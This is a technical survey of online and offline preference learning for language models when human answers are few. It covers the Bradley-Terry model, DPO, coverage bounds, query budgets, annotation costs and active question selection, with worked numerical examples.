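# Online versus offline preference learning when human answers are few

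## What online, offline and a query budget mean

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's judgements of which output is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, such as what makes one explanation clearer or one reply kinder than another. The best-known version for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Offline methods learn from comparisons that people made before training began, while online methods, in one common sense of the word, ask people new questions during training. Human answers cost money and take attention, so the choice matters most to a developer who can collect only a few.

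### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual question is a pairwise comparison, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A query is one such question put to one person. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, but developers mostly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are used because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The winner may still be incorrect or bad, since it only has to be better than the other response.

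Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard statistical model of such choices in 1952. It assigns every response a score, r, and makes the chance that a person picks A over B depend only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With a gap of 0, the chance is 50%. With a gap of 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, so the chance is 1 divided by 1.37, or about 73%. With a gap of 2, it is 88%. Adding ten points to every score does not change the chance, because the formula uses only differences between scores. At a gap of 1, people still pick the lower-scored response about 27 times in 100, so a single answer does not settle which response scores higher. The model also assumes that scores stay fixed. Lambert rejects this assumption in *Lecture 8* because preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed.

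Nobody observes the scores, so developers estimate them with a reward model. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built theirs from Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the reward model so that the answers people gave become probable under the formula above. The correction for each answer is proportional to the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite answer, so surprising answers change it most. For example, the correction is proportional to 27% if the model had given the eventual winner a 73% chance, and to 73% if it had given the winner only 27%. Once trained, the reward model can score any response, including those no person has read.

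The model that writes the responses is the policy: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, with a brake. The reward model is an estimate from limited answers, and a policy that chases its scores too hard ends up producing text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting from the model it started as. They measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: draw responses from the policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, and average. Two identical models have a divergence of 0. The whole objective, in the form Lambert gives it, is to maximise

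average score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has just two possible responses, equally likely at the start, and A scores one point more than B. With β = 1 the best policy gives A 73% and B 27%, at a divergence of 0.11. Halve β, and A gets 88%, at a divergence of 0.33.

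Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), runs this solution backwards. If the scores determine the best policy, the best policy also reveals the scores. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the same probability ratio, plus a constant that is equal for all responses to one prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, which leaves

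r(A) − r(B) = β × ln[policy(A) / start(A)] − β × ln[policy(B) / start(B)]

Substituting that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the developer train the policy directly to make the recorded human answers probable, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the starting model is part of the formula, so training still limits how far the policy moves from it. In its original form, DPO trains on stored pairs and generates no responses during training.

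### Three choices behind one word

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "offline" for the case where developers have only comparisons collected in advance, and "online" for the case where they can collect more as they go. Others define the terms differently. Lambert calls reinforcement learning "online", in contrast to DPO, because it trains on fresh responses from the current policy, no matter who judges them. Asghari and colleagues use "offline RLHF" for a procedure that fits a reward model to old comparisons and then trains the policy on its own fresh responses, which is online in Lambert's sense. Claims about "online" learning in different papers may therefore refer to different things.

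It helps to ask separately about sampling, labelling and selection.

Responses can be sampled from a fixed pool, often the output of older or different models, or from the current policy, which is called on-policy sampling. On-policy sampling is appealing because the policy is corrected on the text it now produces, whereas a fixed pool may contain nothing similar (a lack of coverage). Practitioners use the term loosely. Lambert notes that, for preference data, "on-policy" often means only that the responses came from a recent model of the same family.

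People can answer every question before training begins, or they can answer new questions during training. Answering during training is called live labelling, and it allows later questions to depend on earlier answers.

Selection is how the developer picks the questions. Picking at random is the easy default, while active selection looks for the question whose answer should carry the most information. Asghari and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the system almost nothing, but if the options were "positive" and "Neutral", it would learn something about what people consider correct. To find such informative pairs automatically, they keep 100 slightly different reward estimates and ask about the pair on which the estimates disagree most. *Efficient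 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) traces the idea to the original version of RLHF, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017.

There is no agreed measure of how informative a question is. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that first picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain what to write, and then the pairs with the widest gap in implied score. Under Bradley-Terry, a wide gap makes the answer easy to predict, so this rule is nearly the opposite of asking where the estimates disagree. The paper's results for this one rule are weak evidence about active selection in general.

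Four common procedures combine the choices as follows.

| Procedure | Sampling: responses used in training | Labelling: when people answer | Selection: how questions are picked | New human answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO on a fixed dataset | Fixed pool | Beforehand | Usually at random | None |
| Learned reward model with on-policy sampling | Current policy, scored by the reward model | Beforehand | Usually at random | None |
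| Periodic rounds of labelling | Policy from the latest round | Between rounds of training | Usually at random | A large batch each round |
| Live labelling with active selection | Current policy | Throughout training | By expected information | A small batch at every step |

On-policy sampling with a learned reward model needs no new human answers. Suppose people have compared 10,000 pairs of responses. The developer fits a reward model to those answers, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer updates the policy using the scores. This loop can run through a million responses with only the original 10,000 human answers. An experiment in which this procedure beats plain DPO is therefore evidence for on-policy sampling, not for collecting more human answers. The procedure takes more compute, and the reward model may misjudge responses unlike those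 that people compared.

DPO can also be run online, which places it lower in the table. In the online variants that Lambert describes, the current policy generates new pairs of responses during training, and each pair gets a preference label immediately, in some variants from a reward model. Oh and colleagues ran such a procedure with a language model as the annotator. Both the sampling and the labeling were online, but no person answered questions during training.

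In the periodic procedure that Asghari and colleagues tested, a round consists of 400 batches of 64 answers, or 25,600 in total. After each round they train a new reward model and a new policy from the original starting point, using every answer so far, and the new policy writes the responses for the next round. Shorter rounds keep the questions closer to what the policy currently produces, but each round adds another full training run. Their live procedure avoids the restarts by making a small update after every batch of 64. For each prompt the policy writes sixteen responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and the system asks about one pair. They also ran live labelling with pairs picked at random, so answers can be collected live without a special method for selecting pairs. All the answers in these runs were simulated by a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

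### Two kinds of budget, and the price of an answer

A query budget is the number of human answers that a developer can afford. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally for a setting with two kinds of question. A comparison costs 1 unit, finding out the true answer costs more, and the total cost may not exceed B. If every question is a comparison, B is the maximum number of comparisons.

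The number of answers means little without the number of people who gave them. Most research on language models assumes a pooled budget, with thousands of answers from many people and one reward model for all of them. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built general-purpose reward models, fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over about nine months. Pooling can average out careless answers, but it also averages out real differences in taste, which can be large. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people compared the same 100 pairs of long responses and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

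A system that learns what one person wants has a query budget for that person, perhaps ten or twenty answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, started with 972 judgements, discarded 151 for failed attention checks and similar faults, and kept 821 from 87 people, or about nine each. Ten of the participants came back three days later and repeated 75 comparisons in all, favouring the same response as before 68% of the time. If every pair had the same score gap and the two sittings were independent, that gap would be about 1.4 under the Bradley-Terry model, and a person would pick the higher-scoring response four times in five. The sample is tiny and the pairs surely differed, so this is only a rough guide to how much noise nine answers contain.

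*Skywork-Reward-V2* puts one annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and between 10 seconds and 5 minutes of work. Simple material costs less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people labelled short TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8 cents each, on a platform rate of £9 an hour. Long responses cost more. CH-Wang and colleagues timed their annotators at an average of 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to a difficult question about a document. At £9 an hour that is roughly $1.40, and twenty such choices would take one person two hours and twenty minutes. Most of that time evidently goes into reading, since the average rose only to 455 seconds when the annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked and gave reasons. Which kind of question is best can therefore depend on whether the budget is set in minutes or in answers.

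Tired people also give worse answers. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through seven batches of sentiment labels and found increasingly long runs of the same label, a sign of inattention. The trend was clear for two of the three, and the longest runs occurred in the batches where agreement dropped most steeply. Three people labelling sentiment are weak evidence about pairwise choices, but a plan that asks one user for a hundred long comparisons should allow for the possibility that the answers will get worse.

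Live labelling is also harder to schedule. Lambert writes that a small commercial contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and that the data typically arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, with much of the early data unusable. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. This works for periodic rounds of labelling, but a procedure that updates after every 64 answers needs labellers to be available during training.

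Labels from models cost much less than labels from people. In the TikTok study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. This low cost largely explains why so many experiments on query budgets use simulated respondents. Lambert reports that preference data from models performs comparably to human data in academic work, yet the leading laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

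Three questions matter to a developer who can collect only a fixed number of human answers. Does online learning make better use of those answers than offline learning, and if so, does the gain come from sampling, labelling or selection? How much can the developer learn from ten answers from one person, or ten thousand from a crowd? And do people still give the same judgements when a system questions them live, or does the questioning change what they say they want?

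## Mathematical results on when fixed data fall short

A developer who collects every human answer in advance must choose the questions before knowing what the trained policy will write. If good responses rarely appear in those questions, most of the answers will be about worse ones. Several mathematical results show how large this disadvantage is, and when fresh responses or fresh questions reduce it.

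### Coverage

Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those a good policy would give. A common measure is the largest ratio, across responses, of a response's probability under the good policy to its probability under the source of the data. If the good policy would give a response half the time and the source of the data gives it 1% of the time, the ratio for that response is 50. The measure is 1 when coverage is perfect and rises as coverage gets worse.

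If the starting policy samples both responses in a query independently, the 1% reply appears in 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, of the pairs, so 500 queries yield about 10 comparisons that involve it. Suppose those answers favour the reply, and an update raises its probability to 20%, which lowers the ratio from 50 to 2.5. The reply then appears in 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the pairs, which is 180 of the next 500. About 20 of those pairs contain the reply twice, which leaves 160 informative comparisons. Getting that many from the starting policy would take about 8,100 queries.

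The update has to make the reply more common, though. If the reply has a 73% chance of winning each comparison, it still loses more than half of its ten comparisons about 3% of the time, and the update would then make it rarer. With a first batch of 100 queries instead of 500, the reply has a 13% chance of never appearing. Guarantees for fresh sampling therefore tend to require a minimum batch size.

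### Caution when the data are thin

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied how to choose a policy from a fixed set of comparisons with uneven coverage. They assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity and politeness. Answers about some responses then carry over to others. If people have compared brief rude replies with long rude ones, and long polite replies with long rude ones, the two results together determine the score of an unseen brief polite reply. Under this assumption, a response can be missing from the data and still have good coverage, as long as the data vary in each feature.

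Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting scores to answers, can go badly wrong if the policy then picks the response with the highest estimated score. Suppose A has beaten B in 300 of 400 comparisons, while C has appeared only once, in a win over B. Maximum likelihood puts A about 1.1 points above B, but it puts C as far above B as the model allows, because a wider gap always makes a single win more probable. The policy therefore picks C. If all further answers compare A and B, the mistake persists however many are collected. Zhu and colleagues proved that in one case with four responses, this method scores at least 0.1 points below the best policy on average, for any number of answers above one.

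Their remedy is pessimism: value each policy at the lowest score that is still compatible with the answers, and choose the policy with the highest such value. A's lead over B is at least about 0.9 points at the usual 95% level. C's lead could easily be negative, since a response that scores a full point less than B would still win a single comparison 27% of the time. The pessimistic choice is A. In the four-response case, pessimism makes the shortfall shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. The general result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most about

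constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × (how poorly the data cover the best policy)

where d is the number of features and the constant grows steeply with the range of possible scores. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this dependence on d, n and coverage by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee still holds if another policy replaces the best one on both sides of the comparison. A pessimistic system therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, but it cannot discover that a rarely seen response is better. It would leave the 1% reply rare even if people would love it. The paper points out that an online system can instead use the same calculation to find the pairs whose difference in features the data cover worst, and ask people about those.

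Exact pessimism is hard to implement in a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data contain. How well the penalty works depends on where the developer measures the drift.

### Fresh samples without fresh answers

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compared plain DPO with reinforcement learning on a learned reward model in *The Importance of Online Data*, starting both from the same stored human answers. They call the reinforcement learning online, although it collects no new human answers.

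Global coverage requires that no possible policy give any response more than a constant multiple of the probability the starting model gives it, so the starting model must give every response a reasonable chance. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning.

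A small extension of the earlier two-response example shows why. With β = 1, the best policy in that example gives A 73.1% and B 26.9%. Now add a third response, C, which the starting policy never writes. DPO's training loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B, since these are the only responses people have compared. A policy that gives A 66.2%, B 24.3% and C 9.5% has the same ratio and therefore the same loss. But this second policy has an infinite KL divergence, because the formula divides by C's starting probability of zero, so its value under the full objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues proved that such policies can exist even when the scores implied by DPO are nearly correct, on average, for responses the starting policy writes.

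Reinforcement learning avoids this because it measures drift on fresh responses. Once the policy starts writing C, the penalty rises. The proof needs one more assumption, namely that the reward model's scores never exceed some limit R′ in size. Developers can enforce this by clipping the scores. The divergence then cannot exceed 2R′/β. Both methods have a guarantee of the same form:

shortfall ≤ constant × coverage ratio × √(average squared error of the learned scores)

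For DPO the ratio is the global one, and for reinforcement learning it is the local one, which is never larger.

The contrast is less stark for real language models, which give almost any string some tiny probability, so the penalty is large but finite. If C had a starting probability of one in a billion, the policy that gives it 9.5% would have a divergence of about 1.8, compared with 0.11 for the best policy. Local coverage can also be very poor, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted divergence is 20. A policy could stay within that limit while always giving a response whose starting probability was two in a billion.

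They also tested a fix called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs but measures drift on fresh, unlabelled responses. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, DPO won 44.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and HyPO won 50.5%. The divergence fell from 69 to 49. With a model half the size, HyPO's win rate was about four points higher than DPO's. These figures are averages over three training runs. They suggest that part of the gain people attribute to online learning requires extra computation but no additional human answers.

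Poor coverage does not always hurt DPO. Song and colleagues also show that when responses share features, DPO can raise the probability of the best response even though that response is missing from the data. In that case, DPO may lower the probability of both responses in a pair in the data, a pattern that had puzzled practitioners. Without shared features, DPO can raise the probability of a bad response instead.

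### Fresh answers on fresh samples

Song and colleagues take the accuracy of the learned scores as given, so their theorems do not say how many answers it takes to reach it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, address that question for the case where each round brings new responses and new answers about them. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

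- Answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with fixed scores.
- Policies are linear softmax policies. Each response has d known features, and the policy multiplies its starting probability by e raised to a weighted sum of those features, then rescales. Training adjusts only the weights.
- The target is the policy that best trades off score against drift. It has this form, and its weights have a size of at most R. The starting policy has weights of zero, so R limits how far away the target can be.
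- Responses from the target policy vary in every feature direction, by at least some amount λ.
- Coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target.

Coverage here compares how much the features vary under two policies. C(r) is the worst coverage among policies whose weights are within distance r of the target policy's weights. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is never more than e^(2r), a crude upper bound that is about 403 at r = 3.

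Kim and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error when every pair comes from the starting policy, however the developer processes the n answers. For some starting policies and targets, the expected error in the weights is at least of the order of √(C(R)/n), leaving aside the number of features, so reaching an error of ε takes at least on the order of C(R)/ε² answers. Their construction has one prompt and a target that spreads its probability almost evenly over d responses, while the starting policy makes at least one of them extremely rare. Few of the pairs involve the rare response, and no training method can extract information about it from the others. If the stored responses came from a different model, that model's coverage replaces C(R).

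**Why fresh pairs help.** On-policy DPO, as they analyse it, samples a batch of pairs from the current policy, obtains answers, fits the policy to that batch by DPO, and repeats. A single round changes the guaranteed error roughly as follows:

(new error)² = ξ × C(old error)

The factor ξ is smaller for larger batches. A first batch from the starting policy brings the policy somewhat closer to the target. The updated policy has better coverage, so the second batch reduces the error further, and the process repeats with later batches. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. The policy does not need any special incentive to explore.

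The table shows this calculation for R = 3, using the ceiling e^(2r) as the coverage and a batch just large enough for the first round to halve the error. The last column applies the same formula to fixed data, with all the answers pooled.

| Batches of answers so far | Error bound, pairs from the current policy | Error bound, all pairs from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
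| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.67 |

Fixed data would need about 340 batches to reach an error of 0.081. But the on-policy error stops falling after the fourth batch. Coverage is nearly perfect by then, and the remaining error comes from noise in the latest batch of answers, which more rounds of the same size do not reduce.

**The theorem.** The exact result contains both effects. Choose a shrinking factor η between 0 and 1 and run K rounds with n answers each. Suppose that R and √C(R) are both at least of the order of 1/β, and that n exceeds a threshold proportional to C(R). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

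(error in the weights)² ≤ the larger of M/n and R² × η^(2K)

where M depends on R, d, λ, β, η and, logarithmically, on n, K and δ. The second term falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The first falls only when each batch contains more answers.

To compare totals, Kim and colleagues assume that β is about 1/R, which amounts to saying that true scores have a limited range. On-policy DPO then needs a total of the order of

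the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) × ln(R/ε)

answers, up to further logarithmic factors, against C(R)/ε² for fixed data. The paper's introduction mentions only the part with C(R) and describes an exponential separation. That description fits the extra cost of poor coverage, but not the total number of answers. As ε shrinks, R²/ε² takes over, and both totals grow a hundredfold for each tenfold gain in precision. With R = 3, C(R) = 403 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 90,000 for on-policy learning and about 4 million for fixed data. At ε = 0.001 they give 9 million and about 400 million. The advantage settles at a factor of C(R)/R², or about 45.

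These figures leave out constants, so they are not estimates of how many people to hire. The constants are so large that with ten features, five rounds, 95% confidence and R = 3, the proof's threshold is more than ten billion answers per batch. Proofs of this kind usually use loose constants, and the real threshold is surely far lower. Still, the theorem describes how requirements grow and guarantees nothing for a budget of 500 answers.

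Even with on-policy sampling, the first batch comes from the starting policy, and it must be large enough to contain some information about the rare good responses. Under a slightly stronger condition on coverage, Kim and colleagues show that it helps to vary the batch size, using a large first batch while coverage is poor, smaller ones in the middle, and a large last batch to reduce the noise.

Their experiments favour on-policy training, as the theory predicts, but reward models rather than people gave all the answers, and the on-policy method received more of them. In the summarisation test, on-policy DPO received new labels in each of five rounds, while offline DPO made five passes over the labels from the first round. In a general chat test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, offline DPO won a length-adjusted 41.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo after three passes. On-policy DPO won 39.8%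 after one round and 45.4% after three, so its final lead is partly an effect of more labels.

### Two rounds instead of many

A result in the same paper weakens the case for constant interaction. In the example of the 1% reply, the developer waited for the policy to write that reply more often. But a developer who can tell in advance which kinds of response are rare can include them in the first questions.

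Kim and colleagues do this with an optimal design, a tool from the statistics of experiments. Before collecting any answers, they calculate a mixture of prompts and responses that keeps the largest uncertainty about any response as small as possible. If the features were brevity and politeness, the mixture would include replies that differ clearly in each, even if the starting policy were rarely brief. Half of the questions in each round come from this fixed mixture and half from the current policy.

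Two rounds are then enough. If β is about 1/R and the target error ε is at most on the order of 1/d, each round needs on the order of d × R²/ε² answers, again up to logarithmic factors. This number no longer depends on C(R) or λ, but it is not exactly comparable with the earlier figures because the error here gives more weight to features that vary under the target policy. The developer trains once between the rounds and once at the end, and can prepare half of the questions before training starts, which suits vendors that deliver labels in batches.

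The mixture is hard to build. The method needs a known list of features and has to solve a separate design problem for every prompt. For a language model, someone must also produce text with the desired features, and the model may almost never write such text. The paper's experiments do not include this sampler, so they do not test its value for language models.

### Old data plus a few new questions

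Many developers already have comparisons from an earlier project and can afford some new ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. (Their method shares a name with HyPO but, unlike HyPO, uses new human answers.) In each round, two policies write one response each, and a person compares them. The system then retrains on all new answers and a random sample of old ones. The training loss includes a bonus for moving away from responses that the sampling policy already produces, so new questions tend to compare responses unlike the earlier ones.

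The theoretical bound depends on how many feature directions the old data cover poorly. If h of d directions are poorly covered, the shortfall after T new answers is at most of the order of √(d × h/T), multiplied by a factor for the range of scores. For purely offline and purely online learning, Bose and colleagues prove worst-case lower bounds of the order of √(d²/n), where n is the number of answers. With 100 directions of which 10 are poorly covered, d² is 10,000 and d × h is 1,000, so the same accuracy would take a tenth as many new answers. The old data help even if they contain no response that the best policy would give, because they still cover some of the directions well.

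This comparison somewhat favors the hybrid because it sets the hybrid's guarantee for datasets with few gaps against the worst cases for the other two methods. A purely offline learner might also do well on a dataset with few gaps. If scores range from 0 to 1, the factor for the range of scores multiplies the required number of answers by about 55, which outweighs the tenfold saving in the example. The lower bounds also omit constants, so the result supports only a claim about growth rates.

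Bose and colleagues also ran a small simulation with 500 possible responses and a score built from 100 features. The hybrid started with 500 stored pairs, too few for the offline methods to find a good policy. These pairs counted towards the hybrid's total, so its result at 750 answers used 250 new ones. The hybrid still came closer to the best policy than the purely online and purely offline methods did with the same number of answers. The simulated answers followed the assumed model exactly, which is the most favourable case.

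Old answers may also be less reliable than new ones. A rater who picks the better response 60% of the time provides evidence with odds of 60 to 40, while one who picks it 73% of the time provides odds of 73 to 27. Measured in log odds, one answer from the second rater carries as much weight as about two and a half agreeing answers from the first. A hybrid method that weights both raters equally will understate the uncertainty in directions covered by careless raters. One solution is to keep a range of plausible scores, narrow it using old answers weighted by the raters' reliability, and ask new questions where the remaining plausible scores rank different policies best.

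### Assumptions about models and people

The lower bounds rest on badly chosen starting policies, and a developer's model may be much better. A modern chat model often gives a good reply to an ordinary request. If it does so 20% of the time and an ideal model would do so 50% of the time, the ratio is only 2.5, and using fixed data loses little. Fresh answers should matter more when someone wants replies that the model seldom writes, such as an unusual style or a very specific kind of explanation. A developer can get a rough idea before collecting any human answers by sampling responses from the model and checking how much they vary.

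Zhu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both hold the features fixed in their main analyses and change only the weights, whereas fine-tuning a neural network changes the features too. An answer about one response can then raise or lower the probability of others in ways the theorems do not describe, so fixed data could generalise better or worse than the bounds imply.

The assumptions about people are even stronger. Every theorem here targets a fixed set of scores. Participants in the chatbot-memory retest described earlier often changed their answers within days, and the model has to treat all such changes as random noise. If preferences really shift between rounds, on-policy DPO in its simplest form follows the most recent batch, because it trains only on that batch. A method that pools all answers would average the old and new preferences. The better choice depends on whether the later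 answers are more considered or merely different. Answers pooled from people with different tastes also generally do not fit a single Bradley-Terry model.

Kim and colleagues assume that answers to the new pairs reflect the preferences the developer wants to learn. If a reward model fitted to old human answers labels the new pairs instead, the policy converges to the preferences encoded in the reward model, including its mistakes. With only ten or twenty answers from one person, the amount of information each answer can carry also limits learning, even if coverage is perfect.

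## Mathematical results on what a given number of answers can determine

A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so one answer carries at most one bit of information. Ten answers can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns. Telling apart 1,024 equally likely candidates, such as the combinations of ten yes-or-no traits that someone might want in a reply, therefore takes at least ten answers, even if every answer is correct. This limit applies to both online and offline learning.

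### Bits per answer

Mistakes raise the number quickly. If each answer is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 + q × log₂ q + (1 − q) × log₂(1 − q)

bits. At an error rate of 20% that is 0.28 bits, so ten bits take about 36 answers.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers for ten bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
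| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 27% (a score gap of 1) | 0.16 | 63 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 345 |

The last column is a floor, and a developer who wants to be nearly certain of the result needs more.

Candidates are rarely equally likely, so the general measure of uncertainty is the entropy, H, which is the average of log₂(1/p) weighted by each candidate's probability p. For 1,024 equally likely candidates, H is 10. With error-free answers, the best strategy takes between H and H + 1 questions on average. *The entropy of lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to a respondent who may give up to k false answers. For the same 1,024 candidates, each permitted false answer adds about 3.3 questions.

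### Questions fixed in advance and questions that adapt

Adapting later questions to earlier answers does not always reduce the number of questions needed. If the developer may ask about any group of candidates, they can number the candidates from 0 to 1,023 in binary and ask, for each of the ten digits, whether it is a 1 in the right candidate's number. The developer can write all ten questions beforehand, and the answers identify the candidate exactly. *On Decentralized Estimation with Active Queries* (2013) reports a similar result for noisy yes-or-no answers from several respondents. Questioning them one after another, and adapting each question to the earlier answers, yields no more information on average than asking them all at once with well-designed questions. Either way, the maximum is the sum of what the individual respondents can convey.

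Pairwise comparisons are more restrictive. Suppose a person's ideal reply length is one of 1,024 possible lengths, and their choice between a shorter and a longer reply shows which side of the midpoint between the two the ideal is on. A system that picks each question based on earlier answers can halve the remaining range each time and find the ideal in ten questions. Ten evenly spaced questions fixed in advance leave about 93 possible lengths, and a fixed list that guarantees the exact answer needs 1,023 questions. Adapting helps here because most questions on the fixed list concern lengths that earlier answers have already ruled out.

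Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, analyse the same problem with many features. One person's preferences are a set of weights on the features, and each answer cuts the space of possible weights in two. They prove that picking the question with the largest expected drop in entropy at each step is also optimal for the whole sequence. If the system can construct any alternatives, this greedy rule reaches the theoretical maximum to within a constant factor, and reaches it exactly under moderate conditions on the errors. A fixed stock of responses may not contain a suitable pair.

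The proof assumes that the error rate does not depend on how close the two options are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more likely when the options are closer, and this changes which questions are worth asking.

### Close options and many features

When two responses have nearly equal scores, the answers are nearly random. Suppose a developer asks about one pair repeatedly and chooses the response that the majority prefers. Being right 95% of the time takes 11 answers if the gap in scores is 1, about 43 if it is 0.5, and about 1,080 if it is 0.1. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap. But choosing the wrong response when the gap is 0.1 loses only 0.1 points, so a developer who can tolerate that loss doesn't need to determine which response is better.

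Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, give a bound for many prompts and responses at once. They score responses on d known features, as Zhu and colleagues do, and Δ is the smallest nonzero gap between the best response to a prompt and any other. For each new prompt, their method picks one response at random and, as its opponent, the response that could plausibly beat it by most. It asks a person only if earlier answers leave enough uncertainty about the difference between the two. The total number of questions is at most of the order of

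d² / Δ²

up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many prompts arrive. With ten features the formula gives 400 for a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.1, leaving out constants. The method needs to know Δ beforehand, or the developer has to try several values.

Finding the best of several options is no easier with comparisons than with scores. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) shows that a method that works from comparisons can be used to solve the older multi-armed bandit problem, in which each trial of an option returns a score. Lower bounds on the number of queries in that problem therefore also apply to comparisons with the same gap.

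For language models, Ji and colleagues tried a simpler method called active DPO (ADPO). When the model's predicted score gap for a stored pair is below 1.5, ADPO uses the stored label, and otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction. (One printed formula reverses the rule, but the text and the label counts fit the rule as described here.) ADPO used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.0 on six standard benchmarks, while DPO used 62,000 and averaged 58.7. ADPO did better on three benchmarks and worse on the other three. In the version published in 2025, Ji and colleagues describe this as matching DPO. The selection rule may not explain the result, though. Without the self-generated labels, ADPO averaged at most 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly less than plain DPO averaged when stopped at about 36,000 labels.

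The bound of d²/Δ² also omits a constant that depends on the slope of the logistic curve. In the proof, the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the smallest slope. The curve is about 38 times flatter at a gap of 5 than at a gap of 0, so allowing gaps of up to 5 raises the bound about 1,400-fold.

### Near-certain preferences

Large gaps are hard to measure because the curve is flat at its ends. For a given precision, each extra point of gap multiplies the required number of answers by roughly 2.7. Suppose a weak reply scores 0 and a better one scores either 5 or 6. The better reply wins 99.3% of comparisons if it scores 5 and 99.8% if it scores 6, and telling the two cases apart with 95% reliability takes about 2,600 answers. If the developer has one reply that scores 5 and another that scores 6, 11 answers are enough when the two are compared directly, because the higher-scoring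 reply wins 73% of the time.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that every earlier guarantee for online preference learning under Bradley-Terry grew exponentially with R, the largest possible gap between two scores. Theorists call this exp(R) scaling. It arises because the usual proofs first bound the error in predicted choices, then convert it into an error in scores by dividing by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is about e^(−R) where the gap is largest.

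Their remedy is to keep the two responses in a question close in quality. The current policy writes one response, and an older policy, held fixed for a while, writes the other. After a set number of rounds the newly trained policy replaces the older one as the opponent. Even against a weak opponent, the training produces a policy that is better by some constant amount, so after about R replacements the opponent is good enough for comparisons to be informative. A bonus in the training objective also rewards a high predicted chance of beating the opponent, where earlier methods rewarded a high possible score. The resulting bound on the number of answers is of the order of

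d × R⁷ / ε²

where ε is the acceptable shortfall in score, again up to logarithmic factors and a term for how many reward functions are possible. R⁷ is a polynomial, but a steep one. It exceeds e^R until R reaches about 21.5, where people would prefer the better response about two billion times for every time they preferred the worse. Against e^(2R), the crossing comes at about 6.6. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of a choice is itself a weighted sum of features, which fits awkwardly with a logistic curve, although Chen and colleagues extend the result to more general models.

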